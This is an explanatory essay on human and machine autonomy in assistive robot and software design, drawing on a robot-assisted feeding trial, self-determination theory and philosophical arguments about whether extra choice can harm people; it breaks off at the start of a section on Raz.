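# Human Autonomy and Machine Autonomy: Whether People Can Have Too Much Autonomy and What Follows for Design

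## What human autonomy and machine autonomy mean

Human autonomy means governing one's actions by one's own values and reasons. Machine autonomy is a system's ability to carry out tasks without human direction or supervision. Both matter in the design of robots, vehicles and software agents, because someone has to settle which decisions the machine makes and which it leaves to its user. Philosophers disagree about what human autonomy requires. In psychology, an influential account comes from self-determination theory, a theory of motivation and well-being according to which people need autonomy much as they need food. Some of its supporters see no sign that anyone can have too much autonomy.

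### Ten meals with a robot arm

Jonathan Ko has quadriplegia from an injury near the top of the spine, and caregivers normally feed him. For five days he ate two meals a day at home with a robot arm instead. He helped to design the system and to write up the trial with Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues in *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System* (2025). A camera on the arm's wrist sends a picture of the plate to a web app, where Ko uses a mouth joystick to pick a point on the piece of food he wants. Software outlines the piece, and the arm skewers it with a fork, then waits for Ko's signal before bringing it to his mouth. He can pause the arm at any moment, send it back or steer it himself.

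Those last options gave Ko *control*, the power to determine what happens. He needed it when the face detector became unreliable in some lighting. He did not want the fork "nearing my eyes", so he bypassed the detector and moved the arm manually. This took many small movements and could be tiring. Ko then found a resting position for the arm from which one button press turned a single joint and brought the fork straight to his mouth.

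*Discretion* is the number and importance of the decisions left to a person. The robot gave Ko more control over the fork. He decided which bite came next and when, how fast the fork approached, and how close to his face it stopped. But the robot also narrowed his choice of food. One of his caregivers pointed out that they now had to choose foods it could pick up, and it had difficulty with ramen, which he likes.

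Ko was also happy to give up one decision. The arm avoids collisions by using a software model of the objects around the user, and the researchers discussed with Ko how he might adjust that model himself. "Totally automate that," he said. "Just the thought of it makes my head hurt." Having less discretion would have suited him because he endorsed giving it up. *Volition* means this kind of endorsement, the experience of acting willingly and standing behind what one does.

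*Independence*, doing things without relying on others, is also distinct. An occupational therapist rated Ko's independence at meals on a standard Medicare scale, and it rose from "dependent" to "supervision", the level at which a caregiver stands by and helps now and then. Someone still had to cut the food, refill the plate and pass a napkin. Ko expected that on busy mornings his caregivers would sometimes rather feed him than set up the robot, and he thought that reasonable. He would have little independence at those breakfasts, but he might be entirely willing to be fed. If a care agency instead cancelled the morning visit and left him alone with the robot, he would gain independence and control over the fork against his will. Calvo, Peters and colleagues make the general point in *Supporting human autonomy in AI systems* that people may willingly hand over control and may also resent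 having to keep it.

The *sense of agency* is the feeling of controlling one's actions and, through them, their effects. Tyler Schrenk, who worked on the feeding robot before Ko and died in 2023, hoped for something like it when he said that with a robot "it would be me feeding me". How far this feeling depends on actual control is a matter for experiment. Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, had 24 people steer a robot arm towards objects with a joystick while software corrected the direction. The arm's direction followed a weighted mix:

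executed command = α × robot's command + (1 − α) × user's command

At α = 0 the person steers alone, and at α = 1 the software sets the direction entirely. As α rose, the arm took shorter paths, but participants rated their sense of agency lower, even though they could always stop the arm by releasing the joystick. The participants came from a general pool, and Collier and colleagues warn against applying the result directly to people with disabilities, who may experience agency differently.

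People can also control a machine without meaning to. Several teams have built on the idea of a feeding robot that eaters can adapt to themselves. *FEAST*, for instance, changes the robot's behaviour in response to spoken or typed requests, and was tested in a five-day home trial with two users. *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service* (2026) still lists a system that suits both shared meals and individual habits as an open challenge. Timing is part of the difficulty, and *WAFFLE* (2025) describes a wearable system that predicts from the eater's signals when to bring the next bite and makes the robot proceed or stop. In one round of tests, participants stopped the robot without intending to, because they opened their mouths in anticipation as the fork came near.

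How much of each a person wants also varies. In *Is More Autonomy Always Better?*, Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues (2020) had ten people with mobility impairments try a feeding robot in several modes. In the most automated mode, the user named a food and the robot did the rest. In the least automated mode, the user also chose how the fork should pierce the fruit, at what angle it should reach the mouth, and when. Each intermediate mode automated one of these three choices. The ratings showed no clear preference between the least automated mode and the intermediate ones. One man wanted to set the speed, give a single command, and leave everything else to the robot.

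### A feature of machines, a state of people

Engineers define machine autonomy by what the human does not have to do. *Human Perception of Intrinsically Motivated Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction* (2020) uses "autonomous" to mean only that no human operator directly controls the robot. For social robots, *An extended framework for characterizing social robots* (2019) measures autonomy by how far a robot can do its tasks "without external intervention". The choice of "intervention" over "interaction" is deliberate, since a robot may talk to people all day and still need no help from them. For software agents, *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) similarly defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent's designers mean it to run without user involvement. It distinguishes this from "agency", the agent's capacity to carry out intentional actions. An agent that can only call a calculator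 has little agency, even if it runs unattended for a week.

Even within engineering, "autonomy" has more than one meaning. Collier and colleagues describe their robot arm as low in operational autonomy, because a person had to be involved throughout, and high in intentional autonomy, because the software computed the shortest path to a goal the researchers had set. When a report describes one robot as "more autonomous" than another, readers therefore need to check which kind of autonomy it refers to before drawing conclusions about the robot's user.

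The larger problem is that "autonomy" meant self-rule, first of Greek cities and later of persons, before it was applied to machines. Gransche's *Normgiving Technology?* describes "technical autonomy" as a metaphor carried over from humans. Autonomous people submit to laws they give themselves, while machines remain heteronomous, or governed by laws that others set. A feeding robot that plans its own path to the mouth has no view on whether feeding people is worth doing, and it doesn't mind if a person takes over. Self-determination theory assumes that people have a drive to maintain their autonomy, but robots generally have no such drive.

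*Human Autonomy and Sense of Agency in Human-Robot Interaction* (Glawe, Schmeckel and colleagues, 2026) describes autonomy as a feature that machines exhibit but a state that people are in, rather than an attribute they own. It takes this distinction from *Strengthening Human Autonomy* (Soma, Bratteteig and colleagues, 2022), which proposes the word "datanomous" instead for technology that operates on its own but builds on its data and cannot go beyond them. Soma and colleagues think such technology can strengthen human autonomy if it supports the human "space for action".

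The distinction is useful because a feature stays with the machine while a state depends on circumstances. Ko's robot had much the same software at both meals, but he enjoyed using it at dinner, in front of the television, while breakfast was rushed, when he felt that he ought to be working. Nobody could have predicted that difference from the robot's specifications. Still, the line between feature and state is not entirely clear, since many philosophers define human autonomy as a capacity, which is something a person has. The two descriptions are similar if the capacity has to be effective, because a person can lose an effective capacity when circumstances change.

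### Authenticity, agency and the three psychological needs

Carina Prunkl, a philosopher who works on the ethics of AI, defines human autonomy in *Is there a trade-off between human autonomy and the ‘autonomy’ of AI systems?* as a person's effective capacity to act on beliefs, values, motivations and reasons that are in some relevant sense her own. This capacity has two parts.

The first requirement is authenticity. A person's beliefs and values must be her own and not come from manipulation or some other distorting influence. If Ko wanted to eat alone only because an app had manipulated him into feeling ashamed of needing help, the wish would not be authentic, however strongly he felt it.

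The second part is agency, the effective capacity to make choices, carry them out and take charge of important aspects of one's life. Agency requires both freedom from interference and real options. One participant in the study by Bhattacharjee and colleagues already had a robot arm with no automatic functions. He estimated that using it to pick up one piece of fruit and bring it to his mouth would take about 45 minutes. Trials with the study's partly automated robot averaged a minute and a half. Complete control over the arm's movements gave him very little agency in Prunkl's sense, because eating that slowly was hardly a real option.

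Agency in this sense is what a person can actually bring about. The *sense* of agency that psychologists measure is a feeling, and the two don't always match. Prunkl also thinks that human and machine autonomy differ in the kind of value they have. Western societies treat human autonomy as a fundamental value and build moral and political institutions on it, while a machine's autonomy is valuable only to the extent that it helps with the task.

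Self-determination theory, by contrast, is a psychological theory that defines autonomy by experience. According to *Self-Determination Theory* (Ryan and Deci, 2017), people act autonomously when they feel they are acting willingly and wholeheartedly, and when what they do fits their authentic interests and values. The opposite is feeling pressured by other people or by one's own guilt and shame. Autonomy in this sense is distinct from independence, because people can be either dependent or self-reliant, willingly or unwillingly.

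Autonomy is one of three basic psychological needs in the theory. *Competence* is the need to feel effective in the parts of life that matter to a person. *Relatedness* is the need for connection, which includes being cared for, mattering to others and giving something to them. A meal can meet all three needs, or meeting one can get in the way of another. Ko described a morning when bite after bite succeeded and he fell into "a flow state", which sounds like competence. He also ate dinner with a caregiver who was eating too, and a robot that needed all his attention could have spoiled that shared meal.

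Ryan and Deci define a basic need as a nutrient that is essential for growth, integrity and well-being, and they identify one by observing what happens when people get it and when they go without. People may crave status or possessions without needing them, and the theory often treats such cravings as substitutes for needs that went unmet earlier. People can also need something they do not value. A person who does not care about vitamin C will still develop scurvy after long enough without it, and Ryan and Deci claim that a lack of autonomy likewise harms people in every culture and at every age, whether or not they value it. If Ryan and Deci are right, asking users whether they care about autonomy cannot settle whether a product harms them by thwarting it.

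### How researchers mix the meanings

Researchers in human–computer interaction, the field that studies how people use digital technology, have not distinguished between these ideas, partly because engineers have mostly thought of autonomy as a property of machines. When Calvo and colleagues searched the digital library of the main computing association for "autonomy" in 2019, 90 of the 100 most cited papers were about machines.

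Papers on human autonomy use the word loosely. *How does HCI Understand Human Agency and Autonomy?* (Bennett, Metatla and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 161 papers on human agency or autonomy from 1990 to 2022, and only 58 explicitly defined either term. Independence was central in 50 of the papers, some of which treated autonomy as nearly a synonym for it. Interdependence, meaning reliance on others or action as part of a group, was emphasised in 54, and a paper could be counted in both totals.

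Most of the papers (122) dealt with carrying out actions, which is close to control. Choosing and deciding, which are close to discretion, came up in 99. Only 41 discussed whether outcomes fitted the user's own values and goals, the meaning closest to volition. Yet the papers mentioned self-determination theory, which is about volition, more often than any other theory.

Bennett and colleagues also separated what people could materially do from what they experienced. Eighty papers considered only what people could do, 46 considered only what they experienced, and 33 considered both. The distinction matters because the two can differ. In two of the studies, electrical pulses moved participants' muscles before they could respond to an event themselves. When the researchers delayed the pulse slightly, but still delivered it before participants could respond, participants felt a greater sense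 of agency, even though the machine had caused the movement.

Work on robots shows a similar split. Glawe and colleagues found 22 empirical studies of how robots affect people's autonomy or sense of agency. Some used questionnaires from self-determination theory. Others mainly used a timing test, which relies on people judging the delay between an action and its effect to be shorter when they caused the effect. Hardly any work connected the two approaches. It is still unclear whether people must feel they are the agents of their actions before they can see those actions as their own in the fuller sense.

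So two teams could study Ko's ten meals and correctly report opposite results. A team that measured his independence would record a gain, while one that counted the dishes he could choose from would record a loss. Anyone deciding how such a robot should work has to know which of these is at stake, and then answer three questions. Can a person have too much autonomy? Does machine autonomy take any of it away? And what should designers limit: what the machine may do unasked, how much they require of the user, or something else?

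## The argument that no one can have too much autonomy

The best-known argument that nobody can have too much autonomy comes from a paper for designers, *Designing for Motivation, Engagement and Wellbeing in Digital Experience* (Peters, Calvo and Ryan, 2018). Peters and her colleagues wanted to help designers make products that are good for people as well as absorbing. In their view, earlier frameworks gave designers no way to tell healthy engagement from addiction. They proposed designing for the three needs of self-determination theory, which Ryan had founded with Edward Deci. One attraction of these needs, they wrote, is that they are "always safe targets for design", because people never "overfill" on them.

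Peters and colleagues contrast volition with stimulation, which the design researcher Marc Hassenzahl and his colleagues had included in their own list of needs. People can have too much stimulation, so a designer who aims at it has to find the right amount. Peters and colleagues think volition has no such limit, since nobody feels "too willing" to act. They say the same of competence and relatedness. People bored by an easy task don't wish they were worse at it, and too much unwanted company is not too much closeness.

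Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Autonomy, in the sense of volition, is a basic psychological need. Satisfying it promotes well-being and frustrating it does harm, in every culture and at every age.
2. No amount of volition does harm, because nobody can be too willing to do what they are doing.
3. Designers can safely aim at anything that promotes well-being and does no harm in any amount.
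4. Autonomy is therefore always a safe target for design.

The argument depends mostly on the second step. The first step alone would not make autonomy a safe target, because many things people need, such as water, are harmful in excess.

The argument survives the most obvious objection, that people can be given too much choice. A user given forty settings she never asked for has a great deal of discretion and may well feel harassed by it. But Peters and colleagues use "autonomy" to mean volition, so on their account she has too little autonomy. Evidence that too much choice wears people out therefore doesn't refute the second step.

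The worry about addictive products also suggests some support for the argument. Many companies try to increase the time people spend on a product, and that time keeps rising when users are hooked. Peters and colleagues cite research on video games and other media in which heavy engagement crowded out healthy activities. A man who keeps scrolling while wishing he could stop scores high on engagement and low on volition. A company trying to maximise his volition would have a reason to let him stop.

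Peters and colleagues first word their conclusion as "always safe", but they end the same paragraph by saying that designers can address these needs "without great risk of overdoing it", which leaves room for some risk. They cite no study for either version. Instead, they argue that people would never say things like "I wish I were less competent at this". That may be enough if the claim is about what the words mean, but a claim about what happens to people needs evidence.

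### From "cannot" to "no evidence"

In robotics, Glawe, Schmeckel and colleagues (2025) made a stronger form of the claim. In the first preprint of their review, *Human Autonomy and Sense of Agency in Human-Robot Interaction*, they wrote that "Human autonomy cannot be oversatisfied", citing only the paper by Peters and colleagues. In the journal version, revised in February 2026 and published that May, they wrote instead that studies based on self-determination theory "provide no evidence of an oversaturation" of autonomy satisfaction.

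The new wording makes a much weaker claim. A single person harmed by too much autonomy would disprove the claim that autonomy *cannot* be oversatisfied. The statement that studies provide no evidence of harm describes only the state of research, so it could be true even if such harm were common, provided that nobody had looked for it in the right place. Similarly, a doctor who has tested a drug only at low doses can truthfully say that she has no evidence of overdose, but not that overdose is impossible. To support the stronger claim, researchers would have to study people with very high levels of autonomy, using methods that would reveal harm if there were any.

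Glawe and colleagues give two reasons for the weaker claim. The first is that autonomy satisfaction consistently predicts higher well-being, for which they again cite Peters and colleagues, along with a study of four cultures. Peters and colleagues did not test this, so the first reason depends on the cross-cultural study. The second is that satisfying the need for autonomy does not reduce people's desire for more, for which they cite a set of studies from 2009.

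Glawe and colleagues conclude from this that robot designers should put human autonomy at the centre of their work. That advice does not depend on either wording of the claim that no one can have too much autonomy. It would be good advice even if too much autonomy could be harmful, as long as most people who deal with robots were well below the harmful level.

### What the cited studies measured

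In *Basic psychological need satisfaction, need frustration, and need strength across four cultures*, Chen, Vansteenkiste and colleagues (2014) tested whether autonomy benefits people who place little value on it. In their first study, 324 Chinese school pupils and 359 Belgian university students rated nine statements about their needs from 1 to 5, including three on autonomy, such as "I feel my choices express my true self". They also rated how important each experience was to them. Chen and colleagues combined a self-esteem scale and a depression scale into a measure of well-being, and estimated how strongly each need predicted it when the other two were held constant. The coefficient was .36 for autonomy, .41 for competence and .04 for relatedness, the last too small to distinguish from zero.

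Autonomy did not predict well-being more strongly among people who rated it important (the coefficient for the interaction between satisfaction and importance was .01). This is evidence against the view that people benefit only from satisfying needs they care about. The Chinese result should be read with some caution, because answers to the three autonomy statements were less consistent with each other in China (a reliability of .47) than in Belgium (.69).

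The second study was larger, with 1,051 students in Belgium, China, Peru and the United States, and it measured needs better, using a new scale with separate statements for satisfaction and frustration. Chen and colleagues used half of the sample to build the scale and the other half to test their predictions. Students whose needs were satisfied reported more life satisfaction and vitality, but satisfaction had no separate link with depressive symptoms, which frustration predicted strongly. The pattern was the same in all four countries and did not depend on how much the students wanted their needs met.

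This is good evidence that autonomy is linked to well-being even among people who do not highly value it, but poor evidence about whether people can have too much of it. In the models they set out, Chen and colleagues multiplied satisfaction by importance or by desire to test whether either changed the benefit. They did not include satisfaction squared, which would have shown whether the benefit shrinks or reverses as satisfaction rises.

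When they built the scale, they dropped the statements "I feel like I have a real say in the things I do" and "I feel free to do things my own way", which didn't fit the Chinese data. They suggest that in Chinese both phrases may be closer to independence than to volition. Dropping them made sense for a scale of volition, but it means designers can learn little from the results about what happens when people get more and more say.

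Glawe and colleagues' other reason is that people whose needs are satisfied go on wanting more. They cite *Psychological needs as basic motives, not just experiential requirements* (Sheldon and Gunz, 2009), but Sheldon and Gunz tested something different, whether unmet needs motivate people. In three studies (one cross-sectional, one experimental and one longitudinal), they found that people who felt short of autonomy, competence or relatedness wanted more of what they lacked.

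One finding by Chen and colleagues fits poorly with this argument. They used Sheldon and Gunz's scale to ask students how much they would like certain changes in their lives, such as a lifestyle in which others no longer pressure them. The more satisfied the students were, the less they wanted such changes. This may be partly due to the wording, since a student whom nobody pressures doesn't need that change.

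Whether people's desire for autonomy lasts or fades is weak evidence about whether they can have so much of it that it harms them. Self-determination theory itself distinguishes what people want from what they need, and people keep wanting many things that have begun to hurt them.

By far the largest body of evidence is in Ryan, Duineveld and colleagues (2022), in *We Know This Much is (Meta-Analytically) True*. They reviewed 60 meta-analyses, each of which pools the results of many studies, and converted the effects to correlations, which run from −1 to 1. Three of the meta-analyses bear directly on autonomy and well-being:

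| Meta-analysis | Data | Correlation with autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues (2018) | 36 samples, almost 13,000 people in East Asian and Western countries | Subjective well-being .46 |
| Stanley and colleagues (2021) | 16 studies | Positive emotion .39, negative emotion −.30 |
| Tang and colleagues (2020) | 17 studies of older people | Depression −.27, self-rated health .21 |

These figures are substantial for psychology, where a benchmark cited by Ryan and colleagues counts .30 as large. A correlation of .46 means that autonomy and well-being share about a fifth of their variance. Yu and colleagues found no difference between East Asian and Western samples, which counts against the old objection that only individualists benefit from autonomy.

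Ryan and colleagues also note that correlations between two scales can vary with how much their content overlaps. That could matter here, since a person who agrees with "I feel I have been doing what really interests me" has already reported something close to well-being. Ryan and colleagues add that nobody had yet done a meta-analysis on whether need *frustration* leads to ill-being. Glawe and colleagues rely on individual studies, such as the one by Chen and colleagues, when they say that frustration is what predicts ill-being.

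### Necessary up to what level?

Ding and Kuvaas (2025) point out in *Exploring the Necessary Roles of Basic Psychological Needs at Work* that a high average correlation does not show that people *need* autonomy. In an ordinary regression, more of one thing can make up for a shortage of another, so pleasant colleagues could compensate an employee for having little autonomy. According to self-determination theory, however, people cannot thrive if any of the three needs goes unmet, whatever else they have.

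Ding and Kuvaas tested that denial with a method called necessary condition analysis. They plotted each person's autonomy against an outcome such as motivation. If autonomy is necessary, the upper-left corner of the plot should be empty, because nobody with low autonomy should have high motivation. The effect size *d* is the share of the plot that is empty:

d = empty area above the data ÷ total area where people could have fallen

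A common rule of thumb is that a *d* of at least .1 is large enough to matter. Ding and Kuvaas applied the method to 550 full-time employees in Germany, surveyed once, and to 417 in Britain and the United States, whose needs they measured two weeks before the outcomes. Autonomy had a *d* of .23 in the first sample and .21 in the second for intrinsic motivation (working because the work is enjoyable), and .27 and .26 for vigour at work.

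The result for life satisfaction was much more fragile. Ding and Kuvaas published figures of .11 and .08 after removing one outlier from each sample. With the outlier put back, the German figure falls to .07 and is no longer statistically significant, and the British and American figure falls to zero, because a single employee filled the corner that should have been empty. Ding and Kuvaas defend the removal by arguing that a claim about necessity in social life should allow a few exceptions. But the theory holds that needs "must" be satisfied, which leaves less room for exceptions.

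The method also gives minimum levels of autonomy. In the German sample, nobody who scored below 3 out of 5 on autonomy reached the highest level of intrinsic motivation. Ding and Kuvaas call this requirement relatively low but stress that few people reach the highest level with so little autonomy.

This gives designers a reason not to let users' autonomy fall too low. It doesn't establish whether there is also an upper limit, since something necessary can still be harmful in excess. A harmful excess of autonomy would empty the upper-right corner of the plot, where people with very high autonomy and high well-being would be, but Ding and Kuvaas measured the upper-left corner, where autonomy is low and well-being is high.

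### Is the claim true by definition?

Suppose a woman says that she is too willing to help her colleagues. She may mean that she regrets how readily she says yes. If so, she does not fully endorse what she does, and self-determination theory would count her volition as reduced. If she has no regrets, it is hard to see what her complaint is. Neither case shows her having too much volition. So if the second step of the argument is a claim about how people regard their own willingness, it is close to true by definition and needs no survey to support it.

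Psychologists measure harm separately from volition, with scales for vitality, life satisfaction and depression, so the definition of volition doesn't guarantee that more of it is harmless. A nurse who believes in her work might gladly accept every extra shift and end up exhausted. Defenders of the view can say that the hours exhausted her and that the same hours worked under pressure would have been worse. That is plausible, and researchers could test it by comparing willing and unwilling nurses who work equal hours. But if she took the shifts because she was so willing, her volition contributed to the harm. The comparison would miss this because it holds hours constant, and her willingness is what increased her hours.

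A defender might reply instead that the nurse was never truly willing, because if she had been acting from all of her values, she would have looked after her health. Sometimes that will be right. But if defenders treat every case of harm as proof that the person was not truly willing, no observation could count against their view, and the correlations in its favour stop being evidence for it.

The questionnaires build in a milder version of the same reasoning. Chen and colleagues' scale includes the statement "I feel pressured to do too many things", and agreeing with it counts as autonomy frustration. A user worn down by a machine that keeps prompting her for decisions would probably agree. The scale would then record her trouble as too little autonomy, even though it began with too much discretion. This is consistent with the theory's definitions, but it means that anyone searching such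 data for harm from excess autonomy will tend to find it recorded as autonomy frustration.

Ryan and Deci compare needs with nutrients. People can take in too much food or water, and far too much water can be fatal. But nobody can be too well nourished, because "well nourished" already means having had the right amount. Need satisfaction is like being well nourished, in that it is the state a person is in when things have gone right.

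Designers decide how many options an app offers, how often a robot asks for approval and how much it explains. Peters and colleagues say that options and choices over how a device is used enhance feelings of autonomy, and on average that seems correct. In a meta-analysis that Ryan and colleagues reviewed, Patall and colleagues (2008) found that giving people a choice modestly raised their intrinsic motivation (a correlation of .15), though adding further options seemed to help only up to a point. So there can be a best amount of what designers provide, even if no one can have too much autonomy.

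The third step of the argument therefore needs care, because even if aiming at volition is safe, it doesn't follow that every feature meant to increase volition is safe in any quantity. Peters and colleagues never claimed that a team can safely add controls to a robot without checking whether users act more willingly.

### What a positive correlation can hide

Even if researchers separate volition from harm, the usual statistics are poorly suited to detecting too much autonomy. A correlation measures how well a straight line fits the data, and a rising straight line never turns down. In an invented example, one hundred people rate their autonomy from 1 to 5, with an average of 3.8, about the same as in Chen and colleagues' second study. Their well-being rises by one point with each point of autonomy up to 4, then falls.

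| Autonomy | Number of people | Well-being |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 | 2 |
| 3 | 23 | 3 |
| 4 | 50 | 4 |
| 5 | 20 | 3 |

A fifth of these people have too much autonomy, and they are one point worse off than those just below them. Yet the correlation between autonomy and well-being is .46, the same figure that Yu and colleagues found. Real answers are much noisier, and noise lowers correlations, so a real correlation of .46 would fit a gentler downturn or one that affected fewer people. The example shows that a large positive correlation cannot rule out a downturn, though it gives no reason to think one exists. This is a problem for Glawe and colleagues, who infer that oversaturation does not occur because the link with well-being is consistently positive.

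The standard remedy is to let the line bend:

well-being = a + b × autonomy + c × autonomy²

If *c* is zero, the line is straight. If *b* is positive and *c* is negative, each extra point of autonomy helps less than the one before, and well-being peaks where autonomy equals −b ÷ (2c). With *b* at 2 and *c* at −0.25, for example, the peak is at 4. A negative *c* alone would not show harm, because the peak might lie beyond the top of the scale, and more autonomy would then still help everyone in the sample. Showing that people can have too much autonomy would require a peak within the scale and enough people above it to establish that they were worse off.

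The highest answer on Chen and colleagues' scale is 5, which means "completely true". Someone who feels a sense of choice in everything she does will tick 5, and so will someone who feels it even more intensely. If harm began only above that level, researchers could not detect it from the answers. This could plausibly happen in samples that score high to begin with, such as the Belgian students in the first study, who averaged 4.15 on autonomy.

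Researchers could offer an answer such as "more than I would like". This would work well for discretion, because people can easily say that a robot asks them to decide too much. The answer hardly makes sense for volition, for the same reason as in the case of the woman who was too willing to help. Researchers could get better evidence by following people who already score near the top and recording harms such as lost sleep or neglected friendships, whether or not those people notice them.

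### Balance among the three needs

A finding by self-determination theorists seems to directly challenge the claim that no one can have too much autonomy. Sheldon and Niemiec (2006) found that well-being depends on the balance among satisfaction of the needs for autonomy, competence and relatedness, as well as on total satisfaction. Raising autonomy alone could therefore upset that balance.

Whether that would do harm depends on how much balance matters. Suppose well-being is the sum of the three scores minus a penalty, *k*, for each point of difference between any two of them. Someone who scores 3 on every need has a well-being of 9. If her autonomy alone rises to 5, the sum is 11, but autonomy now differs from each of the other two needs by 2 points, so her well-being is 11 − 4k. She is worse off only if *k* is greater than 0.5. With a smaller penalty she still gains, though less than she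 would with none. A finding that balance matters shows that *k* is above zero, which is not enough to show that anyone can have too much autonomy.

Ding and Kuvaas suggest a different explanation, in which the imbalance itself does no harm. When people's needs are unevenly satisfied, at least one need is low, and if each need is necessary for well-being, the low one limits it. More autonomy would then neither help nor hurt a lonely person. The finding would therefore be compatible with the view that people cannot have too much autonomy, but autonomy would be a poor target for a designer whose users lack something else.

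The more serious risk is that a designer raises autonomy by making another need less well met. A feeding robot with many more options might let Jonathan Ko eat exactly as he wished but leave him no attention for the caregiver eating with him. He might use every option willingly and still be worse off. A defender of the argument could fairly say that he was hurt by the loss of company, not by too much volition. But the designers would have aimed at autonomy, achieved it and made his evening worse, so it is hard to call autonomy an "always safe" target.

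Peters and colleagues partly answer this by telling designers to support all three needs and warning that a product can satisfy a need in one part of a person's life while frustrating it in another. Their claim is easier to defend if it means that designers can keep increasing users' volition as long as this does not reduce their competence or relatedness. The designer of a feeding robot would then consider how it affects conversation at dinner as well as how the user controls the fork.

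## The argument that people can have too much choice and control

A feeding robot could offer so many options that they spoil its user's dinner. Several philosophers and psychologists think people can have too much choice, and a few think people can have too much autonomy itself. Most of their arguments concern discretion, and some concern control. The philosophical debate starts with whether a sensible person could ever have reason to turn down an extra option.

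### How an extra option can do harm

The usual assumption in economics is that she could not. Anyone who gains an option can ignore it, so for a person who chooses well:

value of the old options plus a new one ≥ value of the old options alone

The political philosopher John Rawls assumed something similar about liberty. In *A Theory of Justice*, he reasoned that people choosing principles for their society would want a larger share of liberty, because nobody has to use it, "nor does a person suffer from greater liberty". Gerald Dworkin challenged this assumption in *Is more choice better than less?* (1988).

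Dworkin set aside some easy cases in which having more options is no benefit, as Annegarn (2014) explains in *Parental Responsibility, Autonomy and Genetic Enhancement*. A longer menu is no improvement if the good dishes have gone, and someone betting on the winner of a race does not want more horses in it, since each one makes the winner harder to pick. Dworkin was interested in new options without such drawbacks, and he still found several ways they could do harm.

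Choosing takes time and effort, to begin with. If a council assigns every child to the local school, parents have nothing to compare. Once they can choose, they have to visit schools, read reports and worry about getting it wrong. An invented example shows how this can outweigh the benefit of choice. A shopper has to inspect every item on a shelf before she buys one, and each item's worth to her is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The best of *n* items is then worth *n* ÷ (*n* + 1) on average. If inspecting an item costs her 0.02, she can expect:

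net gain = n ÷ (n + 1) − 0.02n

| Items on the shelf | Average worth of the best one | Cost of inspecting them all | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.48 |
| 6 | 0.86 | 0.12 | 0.74 |
| 24 | 0.96 | 0.48 | 0.48 |

She does best with six items and is no better off with 24 than with one. But this is true only if she has to inspect them all. If she can look at six and ignore the rest, the larger shelf does her no harm. The effort of deciding is therefore a strong argument against forcing people to choose, but a weaker one against giving them options.

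Dworkin's other reasons apply even to people who ignore the new option. One is that they can be held responsible for not choosing it. As Dworkin put it, "my failure to choose now counts against me". His example is amniocentesis, a test on the fluid around a fetus that can reveal some genetic conditions. Before the test existed, nobody could blame a mother for her child's genes. Now a woman who declines it has made a decision, and other people may ask her to defend it.

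New options also bring pressure from other people. If parents could easily choose a baby's sex, a couple with no preference might have to deal with grandparents who had one. Dworkin accepted that people may have a right to some choices, in which case they have to put up with the pressure. Annegarn adds the example of steroids in sport. An athlete remains free to refuse them, but once her rivals take them, refusing may mean giving up goals she has trained for years to reach. The ethicist Thomas Murray called this "free choice under pressure".

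Finally, a new option can change the old ones. Where divorce is illegal, a couple who marry know that neither can leave, and this affects what they expect of each other and what they will tolerate. Once divorce is legal, couples can still stay together for life, but they can't have a marriage that neither could end. Dworkin's other example is the Sabbath. If the law allows work that day, nobody can rest knowing that everyone else is resting too.

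These cases show that the economists' inequality holds only if the old options are worth as much after the new one is added as they were before. Velleman, in *Against the Right to Die*, gives the example of a dinner invitation. Without an invitation, a man is just absent from the dinner. Once he has one, he can attend or refuse, but he can no longer be absent without refusing. Suppose that absence without an invitation is worth 5 to him, attending is worth 4, and refusing is worth 2. Attending is now his best option, so he goes, and he is one point worse off than if nobody had invited him.

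Velleman builds here on Dworkin and on the economist Thomas Schelling, who studied bargaining. A union leader whose members would never approve a pay cut is in a strong position because she has no power to offer one. If the members let her offer a cut, the employer may hold out for it. She may then be right to agree, because a strike would be worse, and still wish that she had never had the power. A night cashier in a shop has a similar reason for not wanting to be able to open the safe, since robbers could then use threats to get it opened.

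Asking people whether they want an option before giving it to them can reduce the burden of deciding, but it doesn't always prevent the harm that an offer can do. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has defended the freedom to "choose not to choose". A patient who can either pick a treatment or let the doctor pick has more choice than one who must pick, and she can avoid the work of deciding if she wants to. But Velleman points out that asking first can cause the same harm as offering. "Would you like me to invite you?" is at least as awkward as an invitation. A teacher who asks a pupil whether he wants to hear about remedial lessons has already told him that he seems to be falling behind.

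Velleman is mainly asking whether the law should give patients a general right to die. He believes that some people are entitled to help in dying, and he assumes for the sake of argument that patients never choose wrongly. He worries that a patient with this option no longer stays alive by default, so the people around her, in a culture he considers hostile to dependence, may expect her to justify staying alive. He accepts that other patients would rightly welcome the option. He therefore identifies a harm to some people without showing that it outweighs the benefit to others, and the same is true of Dworkin's cases.

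### Too much choice, or the wrong choice?

Rawls's defence was that nobody has to use a liberty. In his course notes *Dworkin on choice*, Green (2012) summarises Dworkin's answer that a person can have good reason to object to a liberty even if she never uses it herself, because everyone else gets it too. Rest on the Sabbath is an example. Green's class also discussed privacy, where control over information about oneself can be bad for a person. For instance, if job applicants may withhold their driving records, employers may assume the worst about anyone who does. An applicant with a slightly embarrassing record could be better off if nobody were allowed to share one.

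Dworkin's reasons show that an extra option can hurt a rational person. But except for the burden of making decisions, they have little to do with *how many* options people have. Only the cashier's power to open the safe harms him, and he could have thousands of other options without being any worse off. Someone with very few options could be harmed by gaining just one. It would therefore be misleading to say that the cashier has too much choice.

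Annegarn argues that such an option can also reduce a person's *autonomy*. If genetic enhancement became widely available, parents who objected to it would have to consider it, justify refusing it and resist pressure to accept it, and he concludes that they might have less autonomy than before. That seems right for parents who give in against their own values. It is less clear for those who refuse and put up with the criticism, because they still act on their own values. They bear a greater burden in doing so, and a heavy burden is a harm even when it leaves a person's autonomy intact. If the burden is so heavy that refusal is hardly a real option, they lose autonomy as well, at least on accounts such as Carina Prunkl's that require an effective capacity to choose.

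Dworkin himself valued choice. He thought a person's life is her own partly because she has shaped it by choosing among alternatives. This is a reason for her to have choices about the things that shape a life, but it is little guide to how many she should have.

### Raz on having enough

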